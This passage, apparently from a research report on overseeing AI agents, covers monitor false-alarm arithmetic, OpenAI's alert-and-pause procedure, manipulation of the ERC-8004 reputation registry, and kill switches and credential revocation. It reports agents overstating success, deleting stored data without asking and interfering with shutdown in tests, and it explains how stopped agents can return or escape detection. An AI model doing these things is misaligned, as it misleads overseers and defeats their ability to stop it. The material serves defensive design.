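If each alert took ten minutes to check, the provider would need about 850 hours of staff time a day. Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught them all, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only 90 false ones, a false positive rate of 90 ÷ 999,900, or about 0.009%, which is roughly 1/55 of the original rate.

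The published rates for coding agents are per action, and a session contains many actions. If a judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, at least one false block will occur in about 10% of harmless sessions with 25 actions and 33% of those with 100. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

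The harm from false alarms depends on what follows an alert. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to just one retry, so users can tolerate a 0.4% false-alarm rate. If every alert ended the agent's process, the same rate would ruin many long tasks. Providers have found similar rates troublesome elsewhere. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system for stopping people from extracting dangerous information from chatbots refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing power, and that this limited its practical use.

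One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second, more careful check on whatever the first one flags. In auto mode, this cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses on the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. Another way to reduce interruptions is to page staff only about the worst behaviour. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and simulated tools, its monitor flagged 13.62% of them as low severity, for faults such as overstating success, and 0.063% as high severity, for actions such as deleting stored data without asking.

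A provider could also focus on agents that someone has complained about. Suppose services use identifiers to report 1,000 instances to the provider, and 50 of them are harmful. The same monitor, with the same error rates, would raise 45 true alerts and about five false ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be correct.

### Combining reports from several services

A shared identifier also helps services detect harm that is spread too thinly for any one of them to notice. Suppose an agent sends 100 bad requests, spread evenly over 20 services, and each service investigates after ten bad requests from the same agent. Each service receives five, so none investigates. If they pool their counts by identifier, they see all 100.

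The services could instead lower their own thresholds to five, but honest agents also send occasional bad requests. If honest agents send each service one bad request on average, at random, about one in 270 of them will reach five at a given service. A service that deals with a million honest agents would get about 3,700 false alerts. In the pooled data, honest agents average 20 bad requests and would almost never reach 100 by chance. However, the pool needs a threshold higher than ten, because nearly every honest agent would exceed ten.

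Pooling evidence across services works only if the services agree on what counts as bad and the agent uses the same identifier at all of them. An agent that makes five bad requests at each of 20 services would look like 20 separate agents if it used a different identifier at each, whether to avoid detection or to protect its user's privacy. A model provider can combine evidence from its own customers' accounts without a shared identifier, but only for agents that use its models.

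### OpenAI's alert-and-pause procedure

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alerts, which it published on 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The procedure works as follows:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token of text that it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the sequence of events.
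3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want the agent to continue. It also requires a monitor with few false positives, because otherwise staff would pause much legitimate work when they couldn't clear alerts in time.

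Even if staff meet both time limits, up to an hour can pass between the system flagging a problem and the pause. An agent that sends one request a second would send 3,600 in that time. The first 30 minutes start only when the system flags the problem, so the hour doesn't include any earlier period in which the agent was doing harm.

By 18 August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It did not say what share of its total computing this covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

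According to OpenAI's later technical report, the most severe alerts page staff around the clock, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI was still developing a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responded to a page, and a company-wide tool for halting them by workload, agent or task type. It was also installing more sensors on its computers and extending its reasoning monitors, with the goal of covering every model that has access to tools.

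OpenAI calculates that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by the time of the technical report would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is the company's own reconstruction, and the warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

In September OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. This version can intervene without waiting for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For software that calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

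## Can a shared record of past conduct tell services which agents to refuse?

Monitors assess what an agent is doing now, while a reputation registry could help a service decide whether to deal with an agent based on its past conduct. Suppose a forum catches an agent posting spam and reports it to a registry. When the agent next visits a shop, the shop could look up the agent's identifier, find the report and turn the agent away before it does any harm there.

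A shared record can help a service decide which agents to refuse only if the service can trust the reports in it. That trust is hard to achieve. Under ERC-8004, an open standard with more than 170,000 registered agents, almost anyone can add a rating, and most of the ratings appear to come from groups of linked accounts.

### What a useful record needs

A shared record works only if identities last. If a spammer can get a new identifier for free, the forum's report stays attached to the old one, which nobody uses any more. Reports also have to come from real interactions, or a rival could invent complaints and an operator could invent praise for its own agent.

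Scores from different services have to be comparable. If a forum rates agents out of 5 and a shop rates them out of 100, a 5 from the forum is excellent but a 5 from the shop is dreadful, so averaging them is meaningless. Manipulating the record also has to cost more than the manipulator stands to gain. If a good score would help a scammer steal $1,000, a fee of a few cents per false rating won't deter them.

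Most rating systems help customers choose good sellers, who want to keep their records. A registry for refusing harmful agents depends on bad reports, which the operators of those agents would want to get rid of.

### Escaping a bad record

Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by taking a new identity. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it in a 2001 paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, see each other's records, and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They can change their names at any time.

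In Friedman and Resnick's model, if people trusted newcomers fully, a cheat could take a new name after each fraud and be trusted again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they build a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

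A service can't penalize an agent for a bad record much more than for having no record, because the agent can register again as a newcomer. Suppose a website allows established agents 1,000 requests a minute, allows newcomers 10, and bans agents with bad records. A banned agent that registers again gets 10, so it loses 990 requests a minute until it rebuilds its record. Every honest newcomer faces the same limit. If the website gave newcomers the full 1,000, the ban would have no effect.

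Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which would let services trust newcomers but would keep out people who expect to gain little from taking part. They also considered giving each person only one free pseudonym. Cryptography can hide which pseudonym belongs to whom, but someone still has to check that nobody registers twice.

### Outvoting honest reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities at once to distort a record or a vote. John Douceur named the problem in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which analysed whether members of a network could tell, without a central authority, that two identities belonged to different parties.

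One test is to give every identity a task that uses all of an ordinary computer's capacity. Douceur showed that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member could still pass as 50 members. The network would also have to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker could reuse the same computers to pass repeatedly. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

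Treating each identity as a separate opinion is even less safe with AI agents, because one operator may have good reasons to run a thousand copies of an agent, and all their ratings would still reflect that one operator's opinion.

### How ERC-8004 works

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard in August 2025 to help agents find and assess partners they have never dealt with. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter past entries. Its three registries are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. The version now in use works as follows, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*:

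1. An agent's owner registers it with the identity registry. The registry gives the agent a number and issues a token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry.
2. The owner adds a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can change this link later.
3. A client finds the agent, looks at its ratings and gives it a task. The work happens outside the registries.
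4. The client sends the reputation registry a number. The client can add two tags, such as "uptime" or "quality", and a link to a file of evidence. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage it, but accepts them from anyone else.
5. The client can revoke the rating, though it stays visible, and anyone can attach a response to it.
6. The next client names the reviewers it wants to count and asks the registry for the average of their ratings. It can also download every rating and calculate its own score.

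The third registry, for validation, would let independent checkers record whether an agent did its work correctly. A checker might, for example, repeat the work and forfeit money if its verdict proved wrong. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the networks they studied. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a modified copy of the project's code and documentation, describes this part of the standard as still under revision.

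ERC-8004 is mainly designed for clients who hire agents. A forum could also use it to report an agent for spamming, but only if the forum knew the agent's registry number, which the agent does not have to reveal.

Early drafts of the standard would have made harm harder to report. In the first draft, a client could give feedback only if the agent had authorised it when accepting the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the standard's public forum thread, *ERC-8004*, one contributor recommended dropping the authorisation because it inhibited feedback without stopping false reviewers. The version in use has no such rule, which makes harm easier to report, since a spammer would not authorise its victims to review it. But this version also dropped the limits on scores, which made the ratings much easier to manipulate.

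### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the linked files and recorded the cost of each transaction.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
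| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a registration file. Even the 3% to 15% with a declared service may overstate the number of working agents, because some declared addresses may not respond.

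A shop that consulted these registries would usually find no ratings for an agent, since about 80% of the registered agents had none. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers by 9 June 2026, and 89% of those with any reviewers had exactly one.

Existing ratings are hard to compare. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" seem to have rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, more than 700 entries record an agent's revenue, often in the thousands. Another common tag on Base, "miner-vouch", always has the value 1, which seems to mean "yes". An agent with one such vouch and a perfect 100 for trust would average 50.5, although both reviewers approved of it.

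Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings cite no payment or task as evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Some of these reviewers may have used an agent for free. But on Base, 41% of the rated agents had no registration file at the end of the study, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

### How the study identified Sybils

A new blockchain account needs money to pay transaction fees, and the ledger shows which account first funded it. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments back and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account.

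A shared funder is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove it. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay all their customers from a few accounts, so strangers using the same exchange could look like one group. A company might also pay the fees of its genuine users. An attacker who funded each account from a different source would escape detection. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate, so the percentages in the table are best read as the share of reviewers with linked funding.

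The reviewers' behaviour makes the case much stronger for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of those accounts then became inactive. Independent customers would be very unlikely to produce either pattern. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found similar concentration among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, where one account had written 65.8% of the ratings.

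The purpose of these ratings is less clear. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the activity may be automated testing or an attempt to make a platform look busy. In any case, a shop can't learn much from these ratings about how an agent behaves.

### How one rating can move an average

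Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone wants to change the average to t by adding one rating, v. The new average is (nm + v) ÷ (n + 1). Setting this equal to t gives:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The registry accepts any rating between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so a single rating can greatly raise or lower an agent's average, and no realistic number of honest ratings can prevent this. If an agent has nine ratings that average 80, one rating of 230 raises its average to 95 (10 × 95 − 9 × 80 = 230). The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

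Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 blocks this attack, but someone can still submit many ratings of 100. After k of them, the average is (nm + 100k) ÷ (n + k). To raise it to at least t, they need:

k ≥ n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

An agent with nine ratings averaging 80 would need nine more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median fee on the Base blockchain, those nine ratings would cost about 2.4 cents. Xiong and colleagues applied this calculation to ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100 and found that the median agent on each blockchain they studied needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

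Lowering a capped score is also cheap. Reducing the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to 50 would take 1,549 ratings of zero, which would cost about $4 in total at Base's median fee.

Faking ratings is profitable only if the resulting score brings in more money than the ratings cost. Xiong and colleagues found that the median paid agent on Base had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. This comparison excludes payments that they couldn't assign to a single agent, and it doesn't measure profit, because a manipulator wouldn't capture all of an agent's income. But if services began to admit or refuse agents by score, a good score would become much more valuable, while a false rating would cost the same.

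### Why a median resists better but still fails

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. One extreme rating can't move it far, because it counts as only one rating no matter how extreme it is. An attacker needs more ratings than everyone else combined to control the median completely.

That is an improvement when an agent has many honest reviewers, but few agents do. On Base, the average rated agent has 4.3 ratings, so five false ones would usually be enough and would cost just over one cent in total. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, the 1,553 false ones needed would again cost about $4.

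A registry could count each reviewer only once to limit the effect of repeated ratings, such as those from one reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker could respond by opening more accounts, the problem Douceur described. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. That would make an attack harder, but it could also reduce an exchange's many honest customers to a single vote, because the exchange funds their accounts.

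A median rating can also fail to identify dangerous agents. If an agent does 95 tasks perfectly and deletes someone's data in five others, its median rating may still be 100. A registry meant to prevent harm should therefore list serious incidents separately instead of combining them into an overall score.

### The designers' reply

The designers never promised that the registry's average would be safe to use, and they acknowledged in a later draft that Sybil attacks would remain possible. They described the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expected others to build systems for deciding which reviewers to trust. The version in use calculates an average only after the person asking has named the reviewers to include.

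Some companies have started to build such systems. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes one that counts only ratings that are between 0 and 100 and have suitable tags, and gives less weight to ratings from accounts with little history. Xiong and colleagues argue that filters like these still depend on ratings that are easy to fake. An attacker could, for example, open accounts months in advance and use them occasionally until they looked established.

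The reply is a fair defence of the standard, but a shop must still work out for itself which reviewers to trust, which is the hardest part of the problem. Once it knows, the registry gives it a convenient way to read their ratings.

### What a good record still predicts after an agent changes

Even honest ratings are a limited guide to what an agent will do next. One participant in the forum thread objected that the same agent, given the same task twice, will usually produce different results. A record can still help services estimate how often an agent causes problems, just as an airline's punctuality record shows how often its flights are late, though not whether a particular flight will be.

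However, a short record reveals little about rare harm. An agent that does harm in 3% of its dealings has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row without incident. A service would need about 3,000 clean dealings to rule out a 0.1% rate as confidently as 100 rule out a 3% rate.

These calculations also assume that the agent stays the same, but its provider may replace the model, its operator may rewrite its instructions, or its owner may sell it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity cover its operator, model or software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A service could then see which ratings predate a change. But according to a proposal in the *ERC-8004* forum thread, the standard has no way to check that a running agent matches its published description.

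ERC-8004 makes a change of owner especially easy, because anyone can transfer an agent's token. The registry then clears the agent's payment address but keeps its ratings, so a scammer could buy a good record instead of earning one. Liu found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum changed owner within about two weeks. These transfers probably don't show a trade in reputations, because most happened within a day and a half of the first registration, before the agents could have earned much of a record. Some platforms also register agents in bulk and then hand them to users.

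A registry could start a new record after every change, but an agent whose model changes every month might never reach 3,000 dealings in any one record. Operators could also easily escape a bad record by changing the agent. It might be more practical to keep old incidents visible while giving old praise less weight.

An operator's record may stay useful longer than an agent's. If a company has answered complaints quickly and stopped faulty agents, that history is still informative after it switches to another model.

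An operator can also deliberately build a good record through many small, honest deals and then cheat in a large one, so a hundred honest one-dollar purchases are poor evidence of what an agent would do with $10,000.

### Closed registers, deposits and proof of payment

A closed register accepts reports only from approved members. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A closed register suits the second kind. A group of airlines, for example, could admit only licensed airlines and expel any that filed false reports. An attacker who wanted a hundred fake reviewers would have to get a hundred fake airlines admitted.

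Such a register supplies the central authority that Douceur thought necessary, but also gives it power over who can do business. Airlines might have commercial reasons to list a booking agent that helps customers find cheaper tickets. The register would also miss any harm the agent did to hotels or forums.

An open registry can add a curated list of reviewers. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a format for ratings and counts reviewers who follow it and join a trusted set. It may cap or ignore ratings in other formats, or move the rated agent to a lower tier. Lowering the tier seems risky, because a rival outside the trusted set might be able to downgrade an agent by submitting a badly formatted rating.

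Deposits make new identities expensive, especially for someone creating thousands of fake agents, because each agent needs its own deposit. One proposal in the forum thread would require each agent to lock up money in proportion to the value of the tasks it accepts. If independent judges upheld a complaint, the agent would lose part of its deposit, and the client would receive some of that money.

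To deter misconduct, a deposit must be larger than the expected gain divided by the chance of losing it. If an agent could gain $100 by cheating and had a 20% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $500. The agent must also be unable to withdraw the money before complaints arrive. Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, a deposit of that size would exclude some honest people, such as someone whose personal agent only books gym classes.

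Requiring proof of payment would tie ratings to purchases. ERC-8004 already lets reviewers cite a payment, but the registry doesn't check it. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry verify the payment, ideally by confirming that the reviewer paid the agent's registered account before rating the agent.

The few payments that reviewers already cite show how difficult this would be. On Base, 669 ratings include a payment reference that matches a real transaction, but all but one of those payments went to a shared holding account, so the payment alone doesn't identify the agent. Reviewers flagged as Sybils wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Either coordinated groups were making real payments, or the funding test wrongly flagged some genuine customers.

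An owner could also buy from its own agent through a second account. The money would return to the owner, so 100 fake purchases at $1 each would cost only the transaction fees. A payment platform that took 5% of each sale would add $5, which is still cheap for 100 convincing reviews.

Proof of payment is also the wrong test for many reports of harm, because victims often haven't bought anything. The forum never hired the agent that spammed it, and the gym customer who lost a place in the queue never dealt with Andrew's agent. A forum could instead submit the agent's signed web request as evidence, if the signature covers the content of the post.

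### False accusations and appeals

A false listing can do serious damage if many services rely on the same registry. A rival might invent a complaint, or a service might blame the wrong agent because several share a key. An accurate report can also be misleading. If an attacker hijacks an agent with injected instructions and the operator then fixes the flaw, services may learn little from the incident about how the agent behaves now.

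Requiring reports from two services before listing an agent would prevent many honest mistakes. Suppose two services each deal with the same 100,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful. Each service correctly reports 90% of the harmful agents and wrongly reports 0.5% of the others. If one report is enough to list an agent, each service would put about 500 harmless agents on the list. If both services have to report an agent and their errors are independent, the list would include only two or three harmless agents and about 81 harmful ones.

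But errors often aren't independent. Two services that use the same monitoring software may both misread the same unusual but harmless agent. Requiring two reports also doesn't stop an attacker who controls both reporters, and it delays the listing until a second service has been harmed.

ERC-8004 gives an accused agent's owner little recourse. The owner can attach a response, but only the reviewer can revoke the rating, and nobody can delete it. QuickNode's system removes revoked ratings from an agent's feedback score, but lowers the agent's separate reliability score if reviewers revoke many of them. A hostile reviewer might therefore be able to damage an agent by repeatedly rating it and revoking the ratings.

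*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, would create penalties that remain after an agent breaks the link between its identity and its record. This would make whitewashing harder, but it would also make a wrongful penalty harder to escape. Another proposal in the forum thread would let an agent trigger a community review of a rating by putting up a bond. The bond would discourage frivolous appeals, but even an innocent owner would have to raise the money before the review. If each reviewer account had one vote, someone could control the outcome by creating many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack.

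Under a fairer procedure, the operator would learn of the accusation and see the evidence, and someone other than the accuser would decide the case within a fixed time. Any correction would also have to reach services that had copied the listing. This is easier in a closed register, where an administrator knows the members and can require them to respond. In an open registry, no one has that authority unless the users set it up.

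A shared record would put some agents at a disadvantage even if no one had accused them of anything. TAP would halve the credit for an agent with a single rating and give full credit only at 1,024 ratings. This makes it less useful to pose as a newcomer, but a small company's honest agent might wait years for full credit. A dishonest operator could buy 1,024 ratings on Base for about $3 unless the system also filtered reviewers. Agents that use a different identifier at each service to protect their users' privacy would have trouble building any shared record.

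Services can reduce the harm from mistakes by matching their response to the evidence. A shop might let an unknown agent browse slowly, ask a person to confirm purchases after one credible complaint, and refuse the agent only after a confirmed serious incident. An agent facing a false complaint could still buy something for its user if the user was available to approve the purchase.

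## What does it take to stop an agent and keep it stopped?

A shop that refuses an agent protects only itself. To stop the agent everywhere, someone has to end its process, cancel its credentials or cut it off from something it needs. Different organisations often control these methods, and each can leave something running.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls it | What can continue | How the agent could return |
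|---|---|---|---|
| Its process | Operator | Sub-agents, queued work and scheduled jobs | An automatic restart, or a new copy |
| Its credentials | Operator, or the service that issued them | The process, and any token that is still valid | New credentials |
| A gateway its requests pass through | Whoever runs the gateway, often the operator | The process, and traffic that takes another route | A new identifier, or another route |
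| Its account with the model provider | Model provider or account holder | The agent's software and commands already under way | A new account, or another provider's model |
| The model itself | Model provider | The same, and copies of the model elsewhere | Another model, or one of those copies |

### Ending the process

When an operator ends an agent's process, the agent stops choosing new actions, but actions it has already started may still take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the software reported that the run was cancelled. For example, a payment might go through a moment after the operator sees the confirmation.

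Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action, but some other actions in the run still went ahead during the pause. Khan's main tests used small programs instead of AI models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In simulated customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, which would normally prevent one change from going ahead while another waits for approval.

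Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework. In tests, the gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent has no other way to act.

An agent can also leave work with other organisations' computers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that the agent has passed on. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room and queues the payment. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended. Another computer can still complete the payment because the queue has already accepted it.

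Ending an agent's process also doesn't prevent a restart. Many servers automatically restart a program that stops, a scheduled job may launch it again the next morning, and the user can start another copy. The security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says the product lets an administrator end a running agent, prevent it from launching again on chosen computers and cut off its access to the customer's network.

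The same press release says the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer where the agent runs). This suggests that at launch the product could block an agent's traffic but could not yet end its process on every computer. The ban on relaunching covers only the computers the administrator selects, so it probably wouldn't stop an employee from running the same agent on a home laptop.

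A restart is less dangerous if the old credentials no longer work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes. When a sandbox restarts, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

### Cancelling credentials

An agent without valid credentials can keep running, but it can't use services that require a login. Many companies control their agents' access through an identity provider, a system that checks who is logging in and issues tokens.

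One such provider, Okta, describes its kill switch for agents as a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta says that automatic triggers are planned, and advises companies that need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for their staff.

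In an announcement, Okta says that Universal Logout for AI Agents can "instantly revoke all access tokens". In a product datasheet, it calls manual deactivation an "instant kill switch", but claims only that this prevents new token requests and future authorisations. The announcement may describe a separate or newer feature. Even so, an administrator who has just disabled an agent should not assume that its existing tokens have stopped working.

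Administrators of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can disable one agent, disable the blueprint from which a company creates agent identities, or block new tokens for every agent identity in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. The broadest option still misses some agents, because older Microsoft tools registered them as ordinary applications. Microsoft also warns that when agent identities are disabled, some of its products may switch to ordinary application identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. The product could then keep running with less supervision than before.

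Disabling an identity is usually better than deleting it. According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes a blueprint, a background task later deletes every agent identity created from it. The administrator can restore them within 30 days, but only one at a time once the task has run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four separate states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A company could then suspend an agent immediately and keep the records needed to investigate it.

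### Blocking the agent at a gateway

A gateway is a program that sits between an agent and something it uses, and can refuse the agent's requests. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers one that sits between agents and their models. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how it works:

1. The company gives each agent a unique identity, which appears in the agent's signed tokens.
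2. One policy at the gateway inspects the agent's traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data.
3. An administrator reviews the flags and decides whether to quarantine the agent.
4. A second policy then refuses requests from that identity.
5. If the flag was a mistake, the administrator can restore access.

MuleSoft says that a quarantine takes effect instantly and that administrators can undo it in seconds. It works only on customer-managed gateways where the company has installed the second policy. The policy blocks only exact matches, so if it blocks `buyer-7` and someone registers the same agent as `buyer-8`, the new identity gets through.

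A gateway that controls access to models can quarantine an agent by blocking calls to its model. This stops most agents quickly because they can't use the model to choose their next step, but a command already sent elsewhere can still finish. A gateway between the agent and the services it uses would stop the next command, though the agent could continue to plan.

### Cutting off the model

A model provider can suspend the account that an agent uses to call its model. This doesn't require the operator's help or access to the operator's computers, so it works even when the operator is careless, unreachable or malicious. However, someone must be able to tell the provider which account to suspend.

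If a travel company serves 5,000 customers through one account, suspending that account stops all of their agents, as blocking a shared key would. The provider could instead refuse only the calls for one task, if its records distinguish them. An operator can also get around a suspension by opening another account, switching to another company's model or running a model on its own computers. Some agent software switches models automatically when one is unavailable, so an agent might continue even if no one intends to evade the suspension.

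The broadest control is to stop serving the model altogether. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that this could disrupt critical services that rely on the model, and that it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer should decide. A full shutdown would be excessive for one misbehaving booking agent, but might be justified if a fault in the model made thousands of agents dangerous. It can't stop copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to build today. He recommends that companies control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's.

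In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so operators should keep all these controls where the agent can't alter them. Cancelling credentials at another organisation works whether or not the agent cooperates.

### How other organisations learn of a revocation

Suppose a travel company cancels the token its agent uses on an airline's website. If the airline checks only the token's signature and expiry time, which cancellation doesn't change, the token will keep working until it expires or the airline learns that it was cancelled.

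One answer is to issue tokens that expire quickly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new token. To stop the agent, the company refuses the next request. The airline only has to check the expiry time and avoid exchanging the token for a login session of its own that lasts all day. However, every agent has to renew its tokens constantly.

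The airline could instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid each time the agent uses it. This makes revocation almost immediate but adds a network request to every action. If the issuer's server is down, the airline must choose between refusing agents with valid tokens and accepting agents whose access the company may have cancelled.

As a compromise, a service can check for revocations at regular intervals and remember the result. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a gateway that checked every five seconds. After a revocation, the gateway took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to start refusing all requests. When it lost contact with the revocation server, it refused requests once its last result was too old. This is safer for stopping agents, but a network fault would then halt all the honest agents behind the gateway.

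The issuer can also tell the airline about the revocation. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, approved two standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how organisations exchange security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves, such as a revoked session. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users", so a company can use it for agents.

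In the example, revocation would work like this:

1. The airline asks the travel company's identity provider to create an event stream, and lists the kinds of event it wants to receive.
2. The travel company cancels the agent's access.
3. The identity provider sends a signed "session revoked" event that identifies the session.
4. The airline checks the signature, finds the session and ends it.

An airline that never created a stream receives nothing. The OpenID Foundation's specification also allows gaps in an existing stream. The sender should keep events for later while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it keeps none while the stream is disabled. A receiver can request a test event to check that its stream works, since a broken stream otherwise looks the same as one with no events to send.

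These standards were designed for organisations that already cooperate. A large airline might connect to a few identity providers, but a local gym is unlikely to connect to any. The travel company would have to phone the gym or wait for the token to expire. If the agent logs in with its user's password, there may be no token to expire, so the user has to change the password and end any open sessions. Connecting more organisations may also take time. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that a companion specification, meant to help different companies' systems work together, needed changes and a new review in September 2026.

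### When a delivered revocation has no effect

Even a connected organisation can receive a revocation without acting on it everywhere. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the revocation, so it appeared successful to the sender. But the four disconnected gateways kept accepting the agent's credentials, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect.

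The proportion doesn't indicate a typical failure rate, because the researchers designed the test so that the disconnected gateways handled exactly 112 of the calls. The test shows that a confirmation of delivery doesn't rule out complete failure at some of the gateways. When the researchers restored the connection, none of the calls took effect.

They also ran the test with a working agent that could choose its next step after each result. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls when revocation worked, but allowed 344 calls when it failed, and those calls made 145 changes to files and databases.

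Liu and colleagues propose treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and nobody has seen the agent's actions take effect for a set period afterwards. The check covers only listed gateways, so it would still pass if a company had forgotten to list one.

### How many actions fit into the delay

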